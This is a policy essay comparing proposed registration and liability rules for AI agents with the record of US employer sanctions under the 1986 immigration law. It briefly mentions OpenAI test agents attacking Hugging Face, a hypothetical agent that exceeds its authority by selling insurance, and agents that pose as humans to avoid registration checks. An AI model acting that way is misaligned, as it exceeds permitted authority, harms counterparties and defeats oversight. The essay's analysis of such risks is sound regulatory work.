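# Holding Firms Liable for Unsanctioned AI Agents: Lessons from US Employer Sanctions

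## What deployer liability and employer sanctions have in common

An AI agent is software that acts by itself on behalf of a person or firm, for example by buying goods, signing up for services or changing a database. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, proposed in the *Fortune* essay *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) that governments register such agents and that anyone who does business with one check its registration first. Hadfield had two existing duties in mind. A US employer must check that a new hire may work in the country, and a bank must check that a company opening an account has registered as a business.

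The purpose of deployer liability is to give injured people someone to sue. If an agent takes a customer's deposit and sends nothing, the customer has to find whoever started the agent, perhaps months earlier, and in 2024 no specific rule required that person to leave a name. Even where a trail exists, following it costs money, and people enforce rules less often when enforcement is expensive.

Later proposals are more definite about penalties. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes penalizing commercial buyers of the most advanced AI models who fail to verify that a model has a valid registration, again modeled on the rules for employers and banks. The article also describes a legal duty on anyone who transacts with an AI agent. A regulator could then cut off a misbehaving agent's trade by revoking its registration, because law-abiding firms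 would refuse to deal with it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest making businesses that skip the check jointly liable. Senator Mark Warner has circulated a draft bill on AI agents, which CyberScoop has covered.

The hiring check dates from the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which made it illegal to knowingly employ someone without permission to work in the United States and required employers to examine every new hire's documents. Kitty Calavita's *Employer Sanctions Violations* (1990) recounts that until then the government could deport such workers, but federal law specifically protected their employers. The new penalties became known as employer sanctions. Supporters reasoned that screening at the point of hire would give would-be migrants less reason to come (Phenomenal World, 2025). Nearly four decades later, the Migration Policy Institute,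 a research organization, estimated that more than 9 million unauthorized workers were in the US labor force.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Larch Travel, an invented travel agency, uses an AI agent to rebook customers' cancelled flights. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. Larch is the deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work. A customer who types in a request is a user, and the airline that sells the new ticket is the counterparty. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, which is Larch if the agent buys the seat for Larch and the customer if it buys the seat for the customer. One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026.

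An agent is unsanctioned if it runs without the registration, identification or safeguards that a public rule requires. (Computer-security staff also use the word for tools that employees run without their employer's approval, which is a separate problem.) If a law required deployers to register each agent and state what it does, Larch could break that law by never registering. Its agent would still work well, no customer would complain, and the airline would see an ordinary buyer.

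False registration is harder to spot. A fraudster might register a shopping agent in the name of a florist that closed years ago. The registration number would be valid, but no one could be traced through it. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper on telling people from machines online, describes a similar deception in which an agent admits to being an AI but pretends to act for a user who does not exist.

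A properly registered agent can also act beyond its permission. For example, if Larch registers its agent to book flights and instructs it to raise revenue, the agent might start selling travel insurance. Similar problems arise in hiring, where some workers have no papers, some have forged or borrowed ones, and some hold a visa for one job but take another.

The insurance case would give courts the most trouble. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and that a principal is normally liable only for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. With an instruction as broad as "make $1 million", it is hard to say where that authority ends. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether an agent with such an instruction may use any web platform or must respect limits its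 user never stated.

The timing also differs from hiring. A new hire either has permission to work or lacks it, and in principle the employer can find out on the first day. An agent oversteps its authority later, after it has passed whatever check the deployer or counterparty made. Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer. The registry would record the limits of each agent's authority (how much it may spend, in which markets, and until what date), and a transaction outside those limits would fail, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. That would stop the insurance sales only if the buyers ran the check.

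### Gatekeepers and their conditions

Lawyers call the method gatekeeper liability. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. An accountant who had no part in planning a fraud, for example, can stop it by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman treated gatekeeper liability as one form of third-party liability, and cited the proposals then circulating to penalize employers of unauthorized workers as an example of that broader category.

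Governments widely require firms to police other firms. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2021) describes how public mandates make Facebook monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, Citibank audit call centers for deceptive sales practices, and Exxon review environmental standards on offshore oil platforms. Because the practice is already common, the burden on business is a weak argument against doing the same for AI agents.

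Kraakman nevertheless thought the method suited only some problems. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves must fail to deter it. Private parties must not have enough reason of their own to stop it. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to block it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business. Finally, the law must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

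Employers have had trouble detecting unauthorized workers from the start. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), an employer has three business days to examine a new hire's documents and ensure that they "appear to be genuine", so a good forgery passes. According to *Enforcing Immigration Rules* (Chishti 2012), supporters of electronic checks argue that the government cannot penalize employers unless it gives them a credible system to rely on.

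Agent registries could do much better on this point. In Arbel and colleagues' design, an agent signs its credential with a private cryptographic key, and the counterparty checks the signature against a public register in milliseconds. But while an employer knows that it is hiring somebody, a shop may not know that its customer is an AI agent. Because the duty would not cover human buyers, an unregistered agent has a strong incentive to pose as one. Hadfield also concedes in a 2024 essay that software can run in several places at once, or vanish and reappear, so the law has to define what counts as one agent before anyone can check it.

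Employers may also be unwilling to prevent violations. Kraakman wrote about parties who are not the "primary authors or beneficiaries" of the misconduct, but an employer of unauthorized workers is a beneficiary because it gets their labor. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) notes a similar problem among law firms, investment banks and accountants, which depend financially on the clients they must monitor and may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. An employer has a stronger conflict of interest than an accountant because it profits from the violation itself.

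For AI agents, whether the liable firm is a gatekeeper depends on which firm has the duty. If Larch fails to register its own agent, it is the wrongdoer, not a gatekeeper, and penalizing it is ordinary direct liability. Larch becomes a gatekeeper when it rents an agent from a vendor and has to check the vendor's registration. The airline and the payment company are gatekeepers in both cases, and both earn something from each sale. Arbel and colleagues expect some such counterparties to prefer secrecy because their own business is shady, and many others to avoid looking closely because checking costs money and might lose them customers. They think a voluntary registry would also fall short because accident victims do not choose which agent they deal with and some agents will present false credentials.

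In *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, Manns (2006) applied gatekeeper theory to employers and found a paradox. The state enlists private firms because they can see wrongdoing that inspectors cannot, but the same inside position lets them evade their duty unnoticed. Manns argued that policymakers have mostly responded by raising penalties and have neglected monitoring. The article proposed having workers and competitors monitor employers. Unauthorized workers who reported their illegal employment would receive immunity and temporary worker status, and competitors could sue on the government's behalf.

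This design was untested, but its diagnosis applies well to AI agents. A deployer has logs of what its agent did that outsiders mostly lack. Competitors could sue over unregistered agents as easily as over unauthorized workers. The offer of immunity has no obvious equivalent for agents, which cannot be deported, but a similar promise might persuade a deployer's engineers to report their employer.

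### When breaking the rule pays

The economics of all this fit in one line. Let *G* be what a firm gains by violating the rule, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the authorities catch the firm and penalize it. Let *L* stand for the other costs of being caught, such as legal fees, lost customers or the sudden loss of staff. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, and a firm that cares only about money complies when

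*p* × *F* + *p* × *L* > *G*

As an invented example, suppose an employer gains $5,000 a year from an unauthorized worker, has a 1% chance of being caught in any year, and would face a $2,000 fine and $10,000 in other costs if caught. The expected cost is $120 a year, far less than the gain. To make the violation unprofitable, the government would have to either raise the fine above $490,000 per worker or catch about 42% of violators every year.

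The chance *p* is the product of three chances: that inspectors visit, that they find the violation, and that they can prove what the statute requires. Chances of 10%, 50% and 20% multiply to the 1% above. Employer sanctions use a knowledge standard, so the government must show that the firm knew, or that the law should treat it as having known. A firm that takes care not to find out therefore lowers its own risk. Strict liability, which needs no proof of knowledge, would raise the last chance from 20% to 100% and *p* from 1% to 5%. The left side would rise to $600, still far short of $5,000. Changing the legal standard can help a good deal and still not be enough if inspections are rare. US criminal cases suggest how small *p* can get. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the government has prosecuted fewer than 15 employers a year in most years since 1986.

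*G* includes what the firm saves by not checking. *Employer Sanctions* (Stark and Jakubek, 2021) models a profit-maximizing firm that moves managers from supervising production to verifying workers once sanctions are steep enough, which lowers its production. An automatic look-up of an agent's registration would make this part of *G* tiny. The rest of *G* is the business the firm keeps by accepting unregistered agents. Morgan Stanley estimated that 23% of Americans had made purchases using AI over a 30-day period, according to CyberScoop, and a shop that turned away unregistered agents might lose some of those sales to a shop that accepted them.

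*L* may also look different for AI. A deployer whose agent loses its registration could lose every customer who checks for it, which would hurt many firms far more than a fine. But if counterparties find it cheaper to ignore the rule than to check, a deployer loses little when its agent is deregistered. Much of the force of penalties on deployers therefore depends on the penalties on counterparties.

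The formula also assumes a firm that can pay. A fraudster behind the defunct florist has no assets to pay a fine and no reputation to lose, so raising *F* does not help.

### What the hiring record can test

No published work appears to compare liability for deployers, or the registration of AI agents, with the record of employer sanctions. Hadfield's 2024 essay and 2026 article use the hiring check as a model without examining how it performed. Arbel and colleagues instead cite the identity checks of banks, hotels and notaries. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, starts from corporate registration and securities identifiers, and hopes that legal protections for those who register and an insurance market will sustain the system without government mandates. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an expert workshop that needs no new legislation and lets counterparties check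 as much or as little as they like. Nobody has to evade an optional check, but it also changes nothing for counterparties that choose not to ask.

The shops and websites that deal with AI agents resemble employers much more than they resemble banks. Employers number in the millions, and most never see an inspector. Banks may look like a more flattering comparison because they do verify their customers, but there are few of them, and supervisors examine them regularly.

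Five causes explain most of the failure of employer sanctions, and any of them could recur with AI agents:

1. Weak verification. The check that the law demanded of employers could not tell authorized from unauthorized workers, so a firm could do everything required and still hire the wrong people.

2. Document fraud. The check gave people a reason to buy false papers. The libertarian Cato Institute makes this complaint, and so does Fishman (2025), in *E-Verify and the Invasion of the Identity Snatchers*, published by a group that wants stricter immigration enforcement. The two sides agree on little else.

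3. Subcontracting. A firm can have its work done by a contractor's employees, in which case the contractor carries the duty to check and the firm that benefits can say it knew nothing. A deployer that rents its agents from a vendor could say much the same.

4. Selective enforcement. The authorities can spend their effort on the workers and on a few conspicuous employers, and the rest learn that their own *p* is close to zero.

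5. The politics of non-enforcement. When penalties start to bite, the firms that pay them complain to their representatives, who lean on the agency to stop. The pressure is likely to be strongest where an industry depends most on the violation, and with AI agents that could be a large part of the economy within a few years.

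## The 1986 hiring law and its paper check

Before 1986, a clause in the 1952 immigration law protected employers who hired people in the country illegally. The law made it a crime to harbor such people but specified that employing them did not count as harboring. The clause became known as the Texas Proviso, as the Migration Policy Institute explains.

The Senate had voted for the opposite rule a year earlier. According to the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, Senator Paul Douglas proposed criminal penalties in 1951 for employing a Mexican worker who was in the country illegally, if the employer knew this, had reasonable grounds to suspect it, or could have found out "by reasonable inquiry". Senator Owen Brewster of Maine asked whether a reasonable inquiry meant investigating the birth certificate of a man who said he was not an immigrant. Douglas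 said no, but thought the employer should ask further if the man's appearance, language and lack of papers raised a question. In the House, John Lyle of Texas objected that citizens with Mexican names would have to carry proof of citizenship whenever they looked for work. The House rejected the idea by 125 votes to 55.

The main difficulty, already plain in 1951, was that employers had no dependable way to check who could work, and without one they would judge by looks. In 1973 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, persuaded Representative Peter Rodino to sponsor a new bill, which also failed. In 1981 a federal commission endorsed employer penalties by 14 votes to 2. It added that an effective system needed a reliable way to verify who could work, but its members could not agree on a method.

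### Evidence from abroad and the bargain in Congress

A Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's auditing agency, how similar laws had worked elsewhere. GAO sent a questionnaire to 28 countries and Hong Kong, received answers from Hong Kong and 19 of the countries, and sent staff to Canada, France, Switzerland and West Germany. GAO's *Information on the Enforcement of Laws Regarding Employment of Aliens* (1982) gave two reasons why the laws had not deterred illegal hiring. Employers either evaded responsibility or paid penalties too small to matter. Governments also enforced the laws weakly, because of legal limits on investigations, agencies that did not share information, too few staff and a lack of resolve. Canada's law applied only to employers who hired "knowingly", and Canadian officers saw their role as educating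 first-time violators. Many workers there got around the check with fraudulent social insurance cards or with someone else's real card.

In *Illegal Aliens* (1985), GAO said that this finding concerned only the four countries it had visited, and that better enforcement might have produced a better result. The Migration Policy Institute, like others since, applies the finding to all 19 countries. Opponents of the American bill had been using the 1982 report to argue that employer penalties would fail in the United States too, and GAO answered that it had reached no such conclusion. It then asked nine countries and Hong Kong new questions, and all but Switzerland replied. Five of the eight countries that answered, and Hong Kong, now called their laws a moderate or great deterrent. The Christian Science Monitor's *US hiring bans on illegal aliens can work* reported these answers in time for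 the final round of debate.

The new evidence was thin. US embassy staff gathered it in September and October 1985 by interviewing officials of the governments whose laws were being studied, and several governments could not say how many employers they had penalized. Denmark called its law a great deterrent because the maximum fines were severe, but the fines it imposed averaged about $50. Danish employers also needed the local union's approval for each foreign worker's contract, which may have deterred them more than the fines did. Canada, which had no such requirement, reported 22 convictions in 1984, average penalties of about 300 Canadian dollars, and virtually no effect on illegal employment.

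Congress passed the Immigration Reform and Control Act in 1986 as a bargain that combined penalties for employers, more border enforcement, and legal status for many unauthorized immigrants. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had fought the penalties in 1982. By 1985 they were willing to accept penalties as long as Congress did not, in the words of a Business Roundtable official, "place an undue burden on employers". Opponents of a national identity card got a clause stating that nothing in the section on employer penalties authorized one, and groups that feared discrimination got a new ban on it.

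Representative Charles Schumer, who designed one of the key compromises in the 1986 law, called the whole law "a riverboat gamble". Kammer (2017), in *Forget the border wall, Mr. President*, blames a coalition of immigrant advocates, Latino politicians, businesses and libertarians for removing a mandate to develop a secure means of verification. Kammer is a fellow at the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, but the text of the Act largely supports his complaint. It required the President to monitor the system and improve it if it proved insecure. However, a new identity document or a telephone check would need two years' notice, and Congress would have to vote the money.

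### What the statute requires

Section 1324a of the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* title creates two offenses. The first is hiring a person "knowing the alien is an unauthorized alien", or continuing to employ such a person after finding out. It also covers firms that knowingly obtain unauthorized labor through a contractor. The second is hiring anyone, citizen or not, without carrying out the required check. The government does not have to prove knowledge for this second offense, so liability for paperwork violations is close to strict.

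Employers record the check on Form I-9, which takes four steps:

1. The new worker signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that he or she is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorized to work.

2. The worker shows documents. A US passport or a permanent resident's card proves both identity and permission to work. Otherwise the worker needs two documents, such as a driver's license for identity and a Social Security card for permission.

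3. The employer examines the documents and signs, also under penalty of perjury, that it has verified that the worker is not unauthorized.

4. The employer keeps the form for three years after the hire or one year after the worker leaves, whichever is later, and shows it to inspectors on request.

GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990) listed 17 documents that could establish eligibility to work, ten of them issued by the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the agency that enforced immigration law until 2003. The list included birth certificates, reentry permits and Native American tribal documents, and a shop manager might never have seen most of the 17.

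The manager also did not have to establish that a document was real. An employer meets its duty under the statute if the document "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine", and it need not ask for another. An employer that completes the check in good faith also has an affirmative defense, so it can answer a charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorized worker by proving that it followed the procedure.

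Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the government may treat an employer as having known that a worker was unauthorized if the employer left the form incomplete, had other information that pointed to the worker's status, or showed reckless disregard for the consequences of letting someone else bring in an unauthorized worker. But nobody may infer knowledge from a worker's foreign appearance or accent.

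Congress set these penalties in 1986:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Knowingly hiring or keeping an unauthorized worker, first order | $250 to $2,000 per worker |
| The same, second order | $2,000 to $5,000 per worker |
| The same, later orders | $3,000 to $10,000 per worker |
| Failing to carry out or record the check | $100 to $1,000 per worker |
| A "pattern or practice" of knowing violations (criminal) | Up to $3,000 per worker, up to six months in prison, or both |

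The fine ranges for a first offense overlap, so a firm could pay more for a missing form than for knowingly hiring someone without permission to work.

### One hire with a counterfeit card

Suppose a man without permission to work applies in 1989 to Saguaro Linen, an invented laundry in Phoenix. He buys a set of papers. One employer who answered a GAO survey put the going price at $300 to $500 for a counterfeit Social Security card, an INS work card and an Arizona driver's license. On the form he claims to be a permanent resident. Of 222 unauthorized workers with completed forms whom INS caught in August and September 1989, 127 had made the same claim. The manager compares the photograph with the man's face, sees nothing odd about the card, and signs and files the form.

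Some months later, inspectors discover that the card is counterfeit. If the manager is honest, the laundry has not committed the first offense because it did not know, and it has not committed the second because its forms are in order. It therefore loses the worker but pays no fine.

A dishonest manager can get almost the same result. Suppose the manager prefers unauthorized workers because they accept lower pay, and told the applicant where to buy the card. The laundry has now broken the law, since the manager knew and the good-faith defense does not cover a sham. But the form on file is identical to the honest manager's. To prove the violation, inspectors need evidence of what the manager knew, such as a letter or a witness, and the best witness is the worker, whom the government can deport. According to GAO, INS generally could not penalize an employer whose unauthorized worker had completed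 the form with false documents that appeared genuine.

In the expected-penalty formula, this lowers the last of the three chances that make up *p*, the chance that inspectors can prove a violation they have found. A firm that wanted unauthorized workers therefore had good reason to keep excellent records. By September 1989 INS had cited employers for about 36,000 paperwork violations and about 3,500 violations of the ban on knowingly employing unauthorized workers. Sloppy records are common, which must explain some of the gap, but a missing form is also far easier to prove than what an employer knew.

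The workers INS caught had usually passed the check with forged documents. Agents examined 110 alien registration cards that apprehended workers had used and judged 106 counterfeit. Of 166 Social Security cards, 117 were counterfeit and another 16 were genuine but used fraudulently, such as cards belonging to someone else. These figures cover only workers already under arrest, so they cannot show what share of all new hires used false papers, but they do show that the check had stopped few of these workers.

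### Why an employer may not ask for more

An honest manager who doubts a card might want to see a passport as well, but the Act limits such requests. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, an employer commits an unfair employment practice if, in order to discriminate, it asks for more or different documents than the law requires or refuses documents that reasonably appear genuine. Suppose that Saguaro Linen accepts a driver's license and a Social Security card from an applicant named Miller but demands a passport from an applicant named Garcia. Garcia may be a citizen who has never owned a passport, and he would lose the job to Miller, which is the kind of harm Congress wanted to prevent.

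The rule forbids extra questions only when the employer intends to discriminate. But nervous employers are most likely to doubt applicants who look or sound foreign, and extra questions for those applicants are the most likely to bring a discrimination charge. Representative Lamar Smith, who led an attempt to fix the check in the 1990s, complained that employers who asked for additional documents risked a finding of discrimination. His complaint is fair, but relaxing the rule would have shifted the burden of forged cards onto Hispanic and Asian workers who were entitled to their jobs.

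Congress was worried enough about discrimination to order three annual reports from GAO. If GAO found in the third report a widespread pattern of discrimination that resulted "solely" from the penalties, Congress could use a fast procedure to repeal them. GAO delivered that report in March 1990, with evidence from two main exercises.

The larger was a survey. GAO drew a random sample of 9,491 employers, stratified by region and by the share of Hispanic and Asian workers in their industries. After removing firms that had closed, had no employees or hired elsewhere, it had usable replies from 4,362 of the remaining 6,317, or 69 percent. The questionnaires carried no names and never used the word "discrimination". They asked whether the firm had begun certain practices as a result of the 1986 law. From the answers GAO estimated that, among 4.6 million employers:

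- 227,000 had begun to turn away applicants whose foreign appearance or accent made them suspect, or who presented Puerto Rican birth certificates;
- 346,000 applied the document check only to people who looked or sounded foreign;
- 461,000, or 10 percent, had done one or both of these;
- another 430,000 had begun to hire only people born in the United States, or to refuse people with temporary work papers.

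In the other exercise, GAO tested how employers behaved instead of asking them about it. With the Urban Institute, a research organization, it trained 16 male college students in Chicago and San Diego and matched them in pairs on education, experience and speaking skills. One man in each pair was Hispanic, with a foreign look and accent, and the other was a non-Hispanic white man with no foreign accent. Both applied for the same entry-level jobs advertised in Sunday newspapers, 360 in all. The Hispanic tester did worse than his partner in 31 percent of cases and better in 11 percent. GAO treated the 11 percent as a measure of chance and subtracted it, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. The non-Hispanic testers received 129 job offers and the Hispanic testers 85.

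GAO concluded that the penalties had caused widespread discrimination. The evidence for discrimination is strong, but the evidence that the 1986 law caused it is weaker. GAO had no comparable measure from before 1986 and no group of employers not covered by the law for comparison. The paired applications do not show what caused the discrimination, so the conclusion rests on employers' statements about why they changed their practices. Some may have blamed the law for old habits or exaggerated to get it repealed, though others surely concealed what they did. Two comparisons over time, of job placements by state employment offices and of discrimination complaints to the federal government, found no increase in discrimination after 1986, but GAO thought both too insensitive to detect one.

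GAO's explanation fits the design of the check well. About 78 percent of employers wanted a simpler or better system, and support was 16 to 19 percentage points higher among those who reported discriminating than among the rest. Some employers who were unsure whether a card was real had evidently avoided the risk by not hiring the person who held it.

Congress did not repeal the penalties, and in 1996 it removed the clause that had made their repeal easy. The NAACP, which had lobbied for the penalties in 1973, called for their repeal after the 1990 report. The AFL-CIO did the same in 2000 and also complained that some employers called in the immigration authorities to break up union drives.

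### A good start and a bad result

Early judgments of the law were otherwise favorable. *Enforcing employer sanctions* (Fix and Hill 1990), a joint study by the RAND Corporation and the Urban Institute, concluded that the government had essentially met four challenges in the first three years. It had to establish that the new rules were legitimate, meet the strict legal standards for regulating business, turn an agency built to deal with immigrants into one that could inspect employers, and police a vast number of hires with few investigators.

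Chishti and Kamasaki, in *IRCA in Retrospect*, a 2014 brief for the Migration Policy Institute, called the same penalties "notoriously ineffective". The estimated number of unauthorized immigrants had grown from 4 million in 1986 to 11.5 million. They blamed the statute itself more than the officials who carried it out, and described high compliance on paper alongside rampant use of false documents.

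These verdicts concern different questions. Fix and Hill judged how well the agencies had set up a new program. GAO likewise called the program "satisfactory" in 1990 because INS had reasonable procedures for educating employers and for finding and fining violators, which is a low standard. GAO was less definite about whether the law worked, saying only that it had "apparently" reduced illegal immigration. It cited a statistical study, two surveys in Mexico, and a finding that about 16 percent of the workers caught in employer investigations reported difficulty finding a job because of the check, a modest share for a law meant to cut off jobs.

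The growth in the unauthorized population is also imperfect evidence that the law failed. Nobody knows how many people would have come without it, and Chishti and Kamasaki themselves think its deepest flaw was offering too few legal routes for the workers the economy would later demand. Still, people came largely for work, and millions of them found it. The law may well have deterred hiring at first and then become less effective. Employers who took it seriously in 1987 had several years to learn how seldom inspectors came and how well a completed form protected them. Fix and Hill had warned that weak enforcement could have this effect.

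More inspectors would have raised the chance of a visit, and probably of finding unauthorized workers, but would not have made it much easier to prove that employers knew those workers were unauthorized. The Migration Policy Institute suggests that this difficulty may also help explain why INS moved its staff to other work, since investigators had little to gain from cases they could seldom win. If so, the weak check reduced the amount of enforcement as well as making it less productive.

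### The standard of proof and the quality of the check

Congress might have tried to repair the law by dropping the knowledge standard and keeping the paper check. Saguaro Linen would then pay a fine for every forged card its manager missed, however careful the manager was. Because the manager cannot tell good forgeries from real cards, the firm could protect itself only by avoiding applicants who seemed likely to have forged ones. In the GAO survey, one employer in ten had moved toward avoiding such applicants, even though the law let them accept a convincing forgery without penalty. Strict liability would have given the other employers a reason to do the same.

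Improving the check while keeping the knowledge standard works better, because a reliable check produces evidence of knowledge. If the laundry had to consult a dependable register to see whether the applicant was authorized to work, the result would be on file. A manager who hired him after a "no" clearly knew. A manager who skipped the check would have broken the duty to check, which the government can prove without showing what anyone knew. An employer who hired him after a "yes" would deserve the protection that the 1986 Act gave to anyone who merely looked at a card. Barbara Jordan, the former congresswoman who chaired a later commission on immigration, told the House in 1995 that an electronic check would be "a total failure" if it did not lighten the employer's burden. E-Verify, the system that came out of that debate, has serious problems of its own.

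Proposals for AI agents face the same choice. Suppose a law required online shops to deal only with registered agents, but let them comply by recording whatever registration number the agent supplied. This would repeat the problem with Form I-9, and a made-up number is even easier to produce than a forged document. A shop that wanted the sales would keep tidy records of false numbers, and inspectors couldn't tell it from an honest shop. If the shop instead had to run the signature check that Arbel and colleagues propose, a made-up credential would fail immediately, and the shop's logs would show whether it ran the check and what the result was. It would be reasonable to penalize a shop for skipping that check, without requiring proof of what it knew.

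The 1986 requirement that employers check every new hire, citizens included, is harder to copy. Congress made the check universal so that employers would not have to guess who needed checking. A shop required to check only AI agents would have to guess, and if it were fined for every agent it mistook for a person, it would have reason to block anyone whose browsing looked automated, including people who use screen readers or other assistive software. It could avoid guessing by asking every customer to prove that they are either a registered agent or a human, but that would revive the objection that kept a national identity card out of the 1986 Act.

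## Proposals to register and identify AI agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, it was the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. The bill mainly aims to let agents in, unlike the 1986 hiring law, which aimed to keep people out. Warner wants people to be able to send an agent of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts on the largest websites, whose owners may prefer to deal with customers directly. Access would require registration.

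### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers "custodial user agents", which are programs that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform, within limits that the user can revoke. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface through which agents can act on the same terms as the user.

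The agent's provider, meaning anyone who operates or offers such an agent, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. If Larch Travel gives its customers an agent that rebooks flights through a large travel site, Larch would have to register before the agent uses the site's interface. The definition also includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist whose home-made agent tracks her own orders on a large shopping site would have to register too. The draft does not require a separate entry for each agent.

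The FTC may let providers register by self-certifying. The FTC or a private certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft does not specify whether the agent may operate during that time. If it may, a fraudster who registers in the name of a defunct business could have six months of access before anyone checks the claim. Otherwise, an honest start-up could wait six months to open. That delay would fit badly with *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, which promises a regulator "swift enough to approve innovative user services".

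Certifiers would publish standards for agents and periodically assess whether providers meet them. The standards must be at least as strict as the duties in the bill, which resemble those of a trustee. An agent must not benefit at the user's expense, use the user's data for advertising, or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must also keep real-time records of its actions and get the user's express permission before delegating its authority to another company's agent. A certifier would therefore learn much about how Larch runs its agents, but would not verify that a particular agent arriving at a platform is Larch's.

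A certificate creates a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC can rebut with evidence. A completed Form I-9 gives an employer similar protection, although periodic assessments and activity records should make the presumption easier to rebut than an employer's claim of good faith. The FTC could not recognize a certifier that is owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier with fifty clients would meet this requirement but could still lose business by being strict, the same conflict of interest that Tuch describes among accountants.

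A platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, or an agent whose user has withdrawn consent. It may also refuse one that fails the platform's own published privacy and security standards. In that case it must report the refusal to the FTC, give the provider its reasons, and allow 14 days to fix the problem (the draft leaves this number in brackets). The provider can appeal, and the FTC can restore access if it finds the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

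All of these grounds are optional. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says that only registered agents could reach large platforms, which would keep out malicious apps like the one Cambridge Analytica passed off as user-friendly software. But the draft requires only the provider to register. A platform that never checked the register would not obviously break any rule, though the FTC might require platforms to check it when it writes its authentication rules.

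The draft treats a violation as a breach of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule and counts each affected user as a separate violation. It sets no dollar amounts for penalties, but the FTC Act allows civil penalties that now exceed $50,000 per violation, so a provider that mishandled 10,000 accounts could in theory owe more than $500 million. Penalties under the 1986 hiring law started at $250 per worker. The FTC could also deregister the provider, which would cut off its access to every large platform at once.

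But proof could again be a problem, because the Federal Trade Commission Act allows these penalties only if the violator knew, or circumstances show that it should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The draft also attributes an agent's violations to its provider only if they form a pattern or practice. Otherwise the provider must only take "reasonable measures" to keep its agents compliant, so Larch might pay nothing for one disastrous booking.

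The draft bill also does not decide who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a booking its user did not expect. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill leaves such losses to a working group of federal agencies, which would have to develop proposals for dealing with fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

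### Which agents fall outside, and where the bill stands

Most websites fall below the 50-million threshold, and an agent can interact with them without being registered. Davis Wright Tremaine points out a second gap, which is that the bill assumes agents will use a separate interface and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and clicks through a site as the user would. Such an agent has no guaranteed right of access, but its provider apparently has no duty to register it either. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns agents that pass as people.

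The definition also leaves out agents that no user has authorized. Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he introduced the bill, but OpenAI was testing the agents responsible, and no customer had sent them. They would almost certainly not have counted as custodial user agents, so OpenAI would not have had to register them.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors and one action, a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version keeps the draft's registry, certifiers, per-user penalties and review of refusals. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

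Its prospects look poor. On October 1, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that an objection had blocked one of Warner's AI bills, while two of his bills on other subjects passed the Senate. Some Republicans would rather impose liability directly. At a hearing the day before, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri announced an upcoming bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

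Senator Mark Warner's package also includes the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a public registry of the most advanced AI models. The registry is similar to the one in Hadfield's 2026 article, but without the penalties for commercial buyers who fail to consult it. The summary from Warner's office lists no duty on buyers.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026. The bill would require nothing of most firms. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year to write guidance on securing AI agents. In Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance covers four tasks:

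- keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organization's systems;
- verifying who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitoring agents in real time for data theft, manipulation and conduct outside their approved limits;
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any moment.

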